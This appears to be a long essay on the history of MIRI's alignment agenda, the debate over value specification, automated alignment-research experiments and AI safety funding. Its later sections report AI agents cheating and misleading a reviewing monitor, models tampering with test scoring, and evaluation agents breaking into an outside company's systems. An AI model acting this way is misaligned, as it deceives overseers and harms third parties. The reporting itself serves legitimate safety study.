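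MIRI wanted a complete account of good reasoning, derived from principles. Dewey put the chance that this theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25 per cent. He couldn't find a single case in which anyone had used such an account to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that it inspired them, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for its theory. Researchers who had tried to describe modern learning systems in this way had also made little progress.

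He was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. He considered whether MIRI's unfamiliar style had put them off, because something similar seemed to have happened in philosophy. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in the field. But the philosophers he knew who had studied it seriously thought highly of it, and he could find no similar group for the rest of the agenda. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as keeping a system open to correction, so they weren't ignoring everything MIRI wrote.

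Because of these two doubts, Dewey estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He then considered what would happen if they also pursued an alternative, based largely on Christiano's work, of training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It wouldn't need to understand perfectly what people want, because even a rough understanding would be enough for it to know not to kill its user and to ask when it was unsure.

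Allowing for this alternative, Dewey reduced his estimate to about 10 per cent. In effect he thought that in half the cases where MIRI's theory would have been useful, something else would have worked instead. He also expected that if ignorance of the foundations was dangerous, some failures would appear early, in weaker systems, and researchers would notice that they needed more theory. He admitted that a system would not fail early if it behaved well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

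Despite his estimate of 10 per cent, Dewey did not want the work to stop. Few other funders would support it, and someone had to be doing it for anyone to find out if it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. Soares replied publicly that he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in much the same way as probability theory.

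### A market in mathematical statements

MIRI's best result was the one it had kept confidential during the review. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Taylor, Soares and two colleagues wrote up in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements that a computer could settle eventually but hasn't settled yet. The probabilities are prices in a market whose traders are computer programs, each buying and selling by its own rule. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is proved true and nothing if it is proved false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The method sets prices so that no trader whose rule runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

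A market might price every statement of the form "this digit of π is a 5" at 30 cents, for digits so far along that nobody has calculated them. A trader could then sell one share, wait for the calculation, and sell the next. About one digit in ten is a 5, so the trader would receive 30 cents per share and pay out 10 on average. That makes about $200 on a thousand shares, and the trader could continue indefinitely. The method rules this out, so the prices must move towards 10 cents, unless someone finds a quick way of calculating the digits.

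The same condition makes the market's prices logically consistent over time. If "this digit is a 5" and "this digit is a 3" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and never have to pay out more than $1, because the two statements can't both be true. So the prices of mutually exclusive statements can't keep adding up to more than $1.

Two of the papers in Open Philanthropy's review had achieved these properties separately, one for patterns and the other for logic. Soares said neither was particularly compelling alone, and that the simple ways of getting each had seemed incompatible. MIRI's researchers found logical induction while trying to combine them.

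The guarantee applies only in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is. An adviser had already raised this problem about the paper on inductive coherence. A system could satisfy the paper's conditions and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The method is also far too slow to use. Soares had answered a similar complaint about the earlier paper by saying that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He regarded a method that could run on a computer, however slowly, as progress, because the existing ideal methods of learning from evidence couldn't run on any computer.

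In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous grant and close to what Open Philanthropy had decided against a year before. It gave two main reasons. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. By then it had also made several other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

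The funder was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, though it now thought the case was stronger that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The larger grant is therefore good evidence that logical induction was serious research, but much weaker evidence that anyone would use it to align an AI. A single reviewer accounted for most of the change.

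### MIRI changes its mind about what can be done in time

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In 2018 Soares announced that it would keep most new results private by default, which made the new work even harder for outsiders to judge than the old. In December 2020 he wrote that the 2017 directions had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them their main work. He was not referring to the 2014 agenda, which continued on a smaller scale.

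MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and found none that it thought likely to succeed. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It thought that the field, itself included, had made little of the progress needed. Most of its researchers had forecast the arrival of general AI in the autumn of 2023, and their median estimate was nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not try to align such a system until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

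One staff member dissented in the announcement. They thought MIRI was better at research than public persuasion over the medium to long term, and could use its experience with theory to help regulators write safety standards.

When MIRI's leaders made these changes, they still thought that people understood far too little to build a superintelligence safely. They had concluded that nobody would fix this in time, and didn't mean the changes as an admission that the critics had been right about theory. In their 2025 book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building a superintelligence for these reasons. MIRI's experience is evidence that the missing theory is very hard to find, or that MIRI was looking in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that people can build one safely without that theory.

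Some theoretical work went on outside MIRI, but it dealt with a different kind of system. MIRI had tried to describe an ideal reasoner before anyone built one. The 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate uses theory to argue that people can supervise a model that a company has already trained.

### Waiting for better tools

In the 2013 strategy conversation (full transcript hosted by Open Philanthropy), Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems eventually, but found it strange to attempt them with "our current laboratory of pure theory". He expected the hard problems to become easier as AI improved, because researchers could experiment on real systems and use them as tools.

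According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop so quickly that people would have no time left to use the tools once they were much better. He also doubted that an AI could be both very useful on these problems and safe. He accepted that a project might go through a stage of supervising a system because people didn't fully trust its design. But he thought they should still know in principle what the finished design looked like, and should use the system's abilities to get out of that stage as soon as possible.

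Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a hypothetical in which people ask an AI to design a laboratory that makes a protein to cure malaria. The software it writes for the laboratory also contains the beginnings of another, smaller AI, because that is a good way of curing malaria too. The first AI doesn't hide this. It labels the component "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and its explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei objected that people could ask for a forecast of what would happen with and without the component, and the difference would give it away. Yudkowsky replied that someone might have limited the AI to one-year forecasts, believing this made it safer.

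Amodei and Steinhardt thought people could plausibly build a system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky said that such a system without goals might be possible but would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. His estimate looks much too pessimistic for useful question-answering machines, which millions of people have used since ChatGPT. But he had in mind a machine capable enough to design its successors and still free of goals, and it's less clear that he was wrong about that.

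### Ten alignment failures

By 2026 researchers could test Karnofsky's suggestion. Anthropic's post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether language models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. In the experiment it describes, AI agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

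In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a larger test, which they carried out in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and seeking power. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. The agents worked in a loop:

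1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then writes a short paper proposing a method.
2. A monitoring program compares the paper with the agent's code and rejects methods that copy a stronger model or use the test questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it on three to five public tests.
4. The agents share the result and start again, for up to 48 hours.

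The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model tells the truth in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the tests by multiplying these fractions and taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it one third.

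For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent.

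The comparison favored the AI agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck, just as the highest of several noisy estimates in Q-learning is usually too high. In a more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. On these problems, the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

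The team also tried using a model to align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what laboratories would want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the model's score on that kind of audit.

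The methods had drawbacks that the main scores don't measure. The small models got worse at following instructions, one of the three general abilities the researchers tested, for all ten behaviours. For five of them, the score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, by the researchers' count. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reports as a success. However, the count includes only cases the monitors caught, and the same model that powered the agents confirmed them. MIRI's 2014 agenda had warned against asking a system that might be deceptive to work out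 how to prevent deception. In this study, some agents attempted small deceptions while researching alignment, and the safeguards appear to have been good enough because the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Which problems can wait

The experiment supports Karnofsky's view, which was far from obvious in 2013, that AI could do useful alignment research before it became too dangerous to ask for help, but it doesn't cover the problems he was talking about. Chen and colleagues chose these ten behaviours partly because they could use a public test, rather than a person's judgement, to decide whether a method worked. They warn that the results may not apply to research that people find hard to supervise. Nobody has a test for whether a theory of human values is correct. An agent working on one would have to persuade people that it had succeeded, and a persuasive agent could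 do that with a wrong theory.

Waiting for better tools also means that somebody has to build them first, which is part of the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. But a safety case completed just before release would come too late to prevent an accident during testing. The company would need an argument about the system before training it, when there was nothing yet to test, so the argument would have to rest on earlier models and some understanding of how the new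 one would differ.

This is roughly the understanding that MIRI had wanted. Karnofsky could reply that successive models are similar enough for developers to rely on experience with earlier ones. That may be true of most behaviour, but developers with that experience have already missed a serious problem. In its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It couldn't identify a single root cause.

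### This theory, or any theory

The critics were right that people would not use MIRI's theory on the systems that arrived. The advisers had most doubted its value if powerful AI came from deep learning, and ten years later the leading systems use deep learning. When the agents in the August study searched the research literature for ways to correct a model, they mostly trained it on its own better answers or on comparisons between answers, and sometimes edited its internal workings directly. These methods do not require a solution to Löb's obstacle or a theory of logical uncertainty.

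There is much less evidence on whether people can do without any theory. Developers have improved their models a great deal by trial and error, but MIRI's claim was about systems more capable than the people checking them, and getting a small model to flatter its users less is weak evidence about such systems. The incidents at Anthropic can support either side. The audits missed the problem, as MIRI would have expected. But Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased from one model to the next, which it tentatively attributed to better training, and it has since added tests for the behaviour. It may have made its models safer without fully explaining what had gone wrong.

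Better evidence would come from testing the same fixes on several generations of models. If they keep working as the models become more capable, including on failures that nobody had tested for, a theory will seem less necessary. The fixes in the August study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but those models were much weaker than the ones used to evaluate them. If each generation fails in some way that the previous tests missed, the case for theory becomes stronger, especially if a theorist can predict the failure. Dewey said in 2017 that a complete theoretical description would be most likely to change his mind if someone used it to explain or repair a fault in a real system. Researchers could try that now on models that nobody considers dangerous, and would get a clear result whether the theory succeeded or failed.

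## Was specifying human values the hard part?

In Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine called the Outcome Pump gets someone out of a burning building by blowing the building up, because the goal it was given left things out. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could be asked how to rescue someone from a burning building and would not suggest an explosion. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong about how hard it is to give a machine common sense. MIRI's staff replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand people, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

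People had been having this argument since at least 2006. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Bill Hibbard's objection from that year to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard thought the example assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky's answer, as he put it to Amodei in 2013, was that the machine would know the difference, but its goal would not depend on that difference.

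Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought this answer was correct but incomplete. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that MIRI had made a different mistake from the one its critics usually described.

### A score that anyone can read

Barnett began by granting MIRI's main point, that it had never said an AI would fail to understand human values. He later added a warning at the top of his post that he was not claiming MIRI had said this.

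Barnett then distinguished understanding human values from providing a usable *value function*. A machine may understand that its owner doesn't want a flooded house and still lie about it, or say nothing. A value function, as Barnett used the term, lets a programmer enter an outcome and get back a number for how good it is. The programmer could connect the function to a general-purpose planner, which would search for the plan with the best score. Barnett took MIRI's terms "value identification" and "value specification" to mean the task of producing such a function. He argued that MIRI had considered this task hard in its own right, apart from the difficulty of making a machine care about the score.

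He then argued that GPT-4 came close to supplying the function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. He expected later models, which could take in more than text, to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

Barnett defended that standard by citing Yudkowsky's own writing. The Outcome Pump story is about the judgements its user would make, which are already in the user's brain. Yudkowsky had also written that by calling alignment hard, he meant it was hard to get an AI not to kill practically everyone, not that it was hard to match human values perfectly. Barnett therefore thought it inconsistent to demand a function with better moral judgement than people have.

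He concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before, but he did not claim that anyone had solved it. In the comments he said he was uncertain how hard it is to make a machine care about the score and knew of no strong evidence either way.

### Smiles, a cauldron and a cure for cancer

Barnett's historical claim depends on how one reads a few old texts. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a story. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it wants to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover.

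Barnett read this as a story about programmers who write down the wrong utility function, and it does begin that way. A judge with GPT-4's common sense would have rejected both plans. But by the end, the machine can predict that its programmers would object and would change its goal, so it acts in ways that reassure them. Yudkowsky says the programmers may be delighted because it seems to get many new moral problems right. Because the fable already contains a machine that answers moral questions well and is still dangerous, similar answers from GPT-4 don't refute it.

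Soares's 2017 talk is better evidence for Barnett. Soares used the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom's utility function gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else. Mickey might rate a full cauldron and a dry floor at 1, an empty cauldron at 0 and a flooded workshop at −50, but the broom's function leaves out the floor. The broom will pour another bucket if doing so makes it even slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

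Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". He then described two jobs: designing a process that learns the right objective, and connecting that objective correctly to the part of the machine that picks the highest-scoring action. He thought these two jobs together made up most of the critical work, so he treated getting the objective right as a serious problem of its own.

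Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the cauldron example was meant to show how hard it is to express even small tasks as a ranking of outcomes, not that a machine might misunderstand the word "fill". The top-ranked outcome has to be a full cauldron with no serious harm done, and he knew of no simple patch that would produce such a ranking. The example is a fair account of what goes wrong in a machine that maximises a function over outcomes, but it gives a poor picture of the systems people built. Companies now sell agents that carry out small tasks and stop, and nobody had to write such a ranking for them.

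The passage on value learning in MIRI's research agenda supports both sides. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligence that is given the task of curing cancer and steals resources, covers the land with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its makers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible, if not impossible, to write out such intentions in full for a machine. They also warn that it is not enough for the machine to understand those intentions.

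The same passage proposes that the machine learn values from examples instead, as a program learns to recognise cats. GPT-4 learned from an enormous number of examples how to judge outcomes, so its success fulfils a hope in the agenda, even if it came sooner and with less effort than MIRI expected.

### What MIRI said it had meant

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting which answers people would approve of. He argued that building a machine that predicts well is straightforward in theory, even if it takes a lot of work in practice, whereas shaping what the machine prefers is not. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because designers must get all of it into the machine's preferences, which makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. Better prediction would help only in the way that smoother ball bearings would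 help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the design, but their friction was never the main obstacle.

Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made, since Barnett's post had said more than once that MIRI expected AI to understand people. Barnett was right that much of Yudkowsky's reply refutes a claim he had disowned, but the distinction between prediction and preference also bears on the claim Barnett did make.

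Soares came closer to it. He had long thought that most of the difficulty, perhaps 80 per cent or more, was in directing a powerful machine at any target at all, even one as simple as making diamond. He considered choosing the right target a real but much smaller problem, and he didn't think GPT-4 had solved it either. In his view, a superintelligence that pursued whatever GPT-4 calls moral would not produce a good future, because people's approval of ordinary answers isn't enough to establish what they would value in a very strange world. He recalled telling people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

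Barnett asked for a prediction of a task in moral judgement that people could do but models couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only indirectly. The test is also demanding, since very few people have ever come up with such a proposal.

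Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger explained that this meant finding the part of a machine that represents a person's preferences and making it the machine's own goal. The method would have to keep working as the machine's model of the person changed from something simple to a body made of cells and atoms, much as the diamond-maker has to keep track of carbon. A chatbot that answers questions in English doesn't do this. He also pointed out that the paper's abstract says a machine that understands its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

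He then asked what programmers gain by asking an AI whether an outcome is good, when they could already ask a person. Another reader noted that a program could even dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. An AI is faster, since a person who needs a minute for each plan would take almost seven days, without sleep, to judge 10,000. A language model can also read the whole history of a decision before it answers, and a planner can consult it at every step. These are large practical advantages, but they don't make the model's judgement better than the person's.

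### How early the machines learned English

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4, and said this was why they hadn't guarded in their older explanations against readings that became natural only after it appeared. Bensinger also called the phrase "value specification" confusingly vague.

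They treated the timing as a side issue, but it affects what researchers can do. One reader, in a review printed with Barnett's post, recalled that around 2007 people expected a superintelligence to be able to put human values into a convenient form, but thought it would kill everyone first. If a much weaker system can do a rough version of the same job, researchers can use it while they still control it, to screen plans, label training examples or look for bad behaviour in other systems. Barnett guessed that MIRI had thought specifying goals was so hard partly because it expected machines to understand language too late to help.

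He cited a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone for saying that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. The comment is weak evidence about alignment, because the two people were discussing how soon the first ability would follow the second. But it is consistent with what Bensinger conceded about the order in which MIRI expected the abilities to arrive.

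### Two jobs that used to be one

The text that most supports Barnett is an encyclopaedia page on fully updated deference, which he took to be by Yudkowsky. It describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to people. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately found faults in every formal proposal for learning one. These claims are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's recollection that MIRI considered value specification a smallish part of alignment.

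Barnett is right that MIRI treated producing a value function as a hard and important problem. But MIRI is also right that it said in the same years, often in the same documents, that a machine could understand its makers perfectly and still not serve them. Barnett's further claim, that GPT-4 nearly solves the problem MIRI had in mind, is much weaker. The function described on the page has to capture what people truly value "in all its glory" and work on a description of every particle, while GPT-4 gives roughly what an ordinary person would say about a paragraph of text.

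The dispute is partly over what "human values" means. Barnett meant what people say they value when asked, while MIRI usually meant something closer to what they would want after long reflection. Barnett replied that extrapolated volition was an ideal to hope for, not the minimum people need to survive, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's statement about not killing everyone.

The old texts are also ambiguous because of the kind of machine they assumed. In Soares's talk, a program picks whichever action its function scores highest. For such a program, once the function is connected properly, writing the function and giving the machine its goal are almost the same act, so an author could say "specify the objective" without deciding which he meant. With a trained neural network, the two are separate, because the designers choose the score that training rewards but the system may end up pursuing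 something else. By 2023 both sides took this distinction for granted, and each found the half it emphasized in documents written when the distinction mattered less.

### One wrong approval in a hundred

Asking whether anyone has "solved" value specification is less useful than asking three questions about a system: whether it knows what people want, whether a programmer can use that knowledge to score behavior, and whether the system acts on it when something else is rewarded more. Barnett and MIRI agree that advanced models know a great deal about what people want, and GPT-4 demonstrated this for most everyday cases.

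Whether that knowledge can serve as a score depends on how hard another system searches for plans that score well. Suppose a language model judges plans and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the bad ones, with each mistake independent of the others. If a planner proposes 100 bad plans, the chance that the judge rejects all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

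1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

If a judge has a 1 in 100 chance of approving any given bad plan, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 1,000 bad plans is more than 99.99 per cent. If it errs only once in 10,000 times, the chance that it approves at least one of 100 bad plans is about 1 per cent, but this rises to about 63 per cent if the planner tries 10,000 bad plans.

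The same judge can be excellent in ordinary use. Suppose someone with good intentions proposes plans, only one in 100 of which is bad, and adopts the first plan the judge approves. If the judge approves every good plan and about one in 100 bad ones, only about one adopted plan in 10,000 will be bad. GPT-4 can therefore give consistently sensible advice even if it would be dangerous to optimise plans for its approval.

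Real cases may be better or worse than this calculation. A bad plan that gets approved does no harm unless the planner prefers it to the good ones, which it will if breaking a rule makes the task easier. The judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If it consistently favors plans written in confident technical language, a planner that discovers this can get many bad plans approved, and asking a second copy of the judge won't help. But a judge may be far more reliable at recognizing that a plan is bad when it would kill everyone than when it would break a vase, and Barnett's standard mainly requires reliability in cases as serious as the first.

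But the judge sees only a description. If the description of a plan to fill the cauldron leaves out what happens to the floor, a judge with perfect values may approve it. The encyclopaedia page avoided this problem by assuming a complete physical description, which no planner will ever supply. Somebody has to make sure the description includes anything that would change the judge's decision, and a system optimising for approval has no incentive to help.

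### When the score pays better

A reader of the exchange explained why a system that understands people better may not be more likely to act on their behalf. A more capable model can represent every goal more easily, including the wrong ones. Suppose that, given the model's picture of the world, specifying what people want takes 2 bits more than specifying what makes them press the approval button. If training favours simpler goals as AIXI favours simpler programs, the approval goal is four times as likely. That ratio stays the same if a better model takes 5 bits off both. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether training weighs goals this way.

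Other readers thought Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference was too sharp for language models. GPT-4 answers by predicting text, and human feedback has trained it to produce the answers people prefer, so when it predicts a helpful reply, it also gives that reply. Barnett similarly said that GPT-4 carries out its users' instructions and doesn't merely understand them. When he returned to the post about a year later, he said that people around 2015 had imagined a general AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean.

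By 2025 researchers could study cases where models didn't act on their own correct judgements about what people wanted. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that year that some of the most capable models sometimes tampered with the scoring of automatically scored programming tasks instead of doing them. When asked afterwards, a model could say that its user would not have wanted this. This is much closer to knowing what the user wants and not caring than to the case of Mickey's broom, which didn't understand what he wanted. It also shows that getting a model to give a correct judgement, which was Barnett's main interest, is different from getting it to follow that judgement.

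A larger case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, and concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

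These events weaken the argument that good answers from GPT-4 were evidence that later models would respect the limits people set. Barnett made only the narrower claim that models usually do what people mean, which can still be true because these are failures among a very large number of ordinary successes. The events also support his view of the old examples in one respect, since nothing suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they took an English instruction too literally.

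MIRI can fairly say that it warned about these incidents, in which systems that could understand their instructions did not always follow them. But MIRI also predicted, more specifically, that a machine with a lasting goal of its own would behave well until it could safely stop. Agents that try to find out how a test is scored look more like the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gets its reward without doing the cleaning. More training might remove the habit, or it might teach a model to hide it. The incidents can't show which, because they are only the cases that people noticed.

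Yudkowsky and Soares have kept their position. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, on the website for their 2025 book, allows that drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence, but argues that this would probably still end badly because caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's case lacks evidence. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that capable models overstep their instructions, but they are not evidence of how narrow the target is, because that claim is about systems nobody has built.

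Reward hacking also brings back the problem of specification, in a form that neither side emphasised in 2023. A model that tampers with its tests has probably learned to do so because passing tests earned reward, and the tests were a poor description of what its developers wanted. Developers can now describe what they want in plain English, and a model will generally understand them, but they still need a training score that remains accurate when a system is trained to maximise it. They can replace the tests with a language model's judgement, as Barnett's argument suggests, but training would then reward the system for finding plans that this judge wrongly approves.

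## Did the descriptions decide where people and money went?

Whether a description of the alignment problem influenced research or funding is a separate question from whether it was correct. To conclude that a description decided a grant or a hire, we would want evidence that it came before the decision, that the people deciding relied on it, and that nothing else explains their choice equally well.

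### How small the field was

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about risks to humanity's existence, including AI. Figures for AI alone are scarce before 2014. Karnofsky's account of the size of the 2009 theft from SIAI implies an annual budget of roughly $540,000. SIAI spent much of that on things other than alignment research.

Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimated what organisations spent on work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

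| Year | Estimated spending | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all of it at FHI and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grows, and companies begin to take part |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Grants reach university researchers, and DeepMind hires |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New academic centres begin work |

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, about half of that year's total. In 2016 it spent about $1.75 million, little more than a quarter of the total. The share of money going to MIRI's kind of theory therefore roughly halved in a year, even though MIRI's spending rose. Most of the new money went to other people, so nobody had to take money from the theorists to pay for machine-learning research.

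There were also very few researchers. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and was still the largest technical group. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had recently joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. That makes between 11 and 14 people at the four best-known groups. More than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme by then, but their average spending was at most about $130,000.

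These figures are rough. Farquhar guessed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including computing, and estimated how much of their time they spent on safety by talking to some of them and to researchers outside the companies. Several researchers had moved from non-profits to DeepMind or OpenAI, which raised total recorded spending without adding anyone to the field. If someone who had cost a non-profit $30,000 a year made that move, recorded spending would rise by $270,000 a year.

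The field is now much larger. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that it had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, 600 of them doing technical work, and received $110–130 million in philanthropic funding in 2024. That funding is about eighteen times the 2016 total, and the comparison understates the growth because the 2024 figure leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

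These numbers mostly support the founders' complaints of scarcity. When MIRI wrote in 2014 that only a handful of people were working on the problem, two organisations were doing nearly all of the work, and only one of them was mainly technical. Soares's remark in 2015 that nobody outside MIRI was working towards a theory of highly reliable agents also fits the survey. That claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because anyone who defines a problem in their own terms is likely to find few others working on it.

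The number of people counted as working on AI safety depends heavily on the definition. Farquhar left out research on verification, auditing and transparency done for other reasons, because he couldn't easily tell how relevant it was. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included safe exploration and noted that researchers had already studied it extensively. Someone who accepted that paper's description could have counted many more people as working on safety in 2016 than someone who accepted MIRI's. The descriptions therefore affected how neglected the problem looked before anyone had decided what to fund.

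### Neglectedness as a reason to give

The *neglectedness* argument is that a problem deserves more support because few people work on it and it gets little money. It matters especially to donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The reasoning is that researchers tend to do the most promising work first, so each additional dollar usually achieves less than the one before.

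Suppose, as a simple model, that progress depends on the logarithm of total spending S. An extra million dollars then adds

ln((S + 1) / S),

with S in millions. When S is 1.75, as in 2014, this is 0.45. When S is 120, about the level of philanthropic funding in 2024, it is 0.008. By this model a million dollars did more than fifty times as much good in 2014.

The model applies only if somebody knows how to use the money. If Ng was right that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, the first million would have achieved nothing, however neglected the subject was. A subject may also be neglected because experts have looked at it and found no reason to work on it, as Karnofsky once assumed about risks from AI.

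MIRI was short of more than money. Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight others. He would have put anything above it into prizes for solving open problems.

Open Philanthropy cited neglectedness when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It called technical research on the risks possibly one of the most important and neglected causes it knew of, and said MIRI was less likely than most groups to attract traditional funding. Neglectedness helped the cause get money, but it can't explain how Open Philanthropy divided its money within the field. MIRI's theory was the approach that other funders were least likely to support. Yet in 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and gave OpenAI,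 a laboratory with famous backers, $30 million, eight times as much. Both grants covered three years.

### What Elon Musk paid for

In January 2015, days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, more than five times what the field had spent in all of 2014. In July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of the $7 million.

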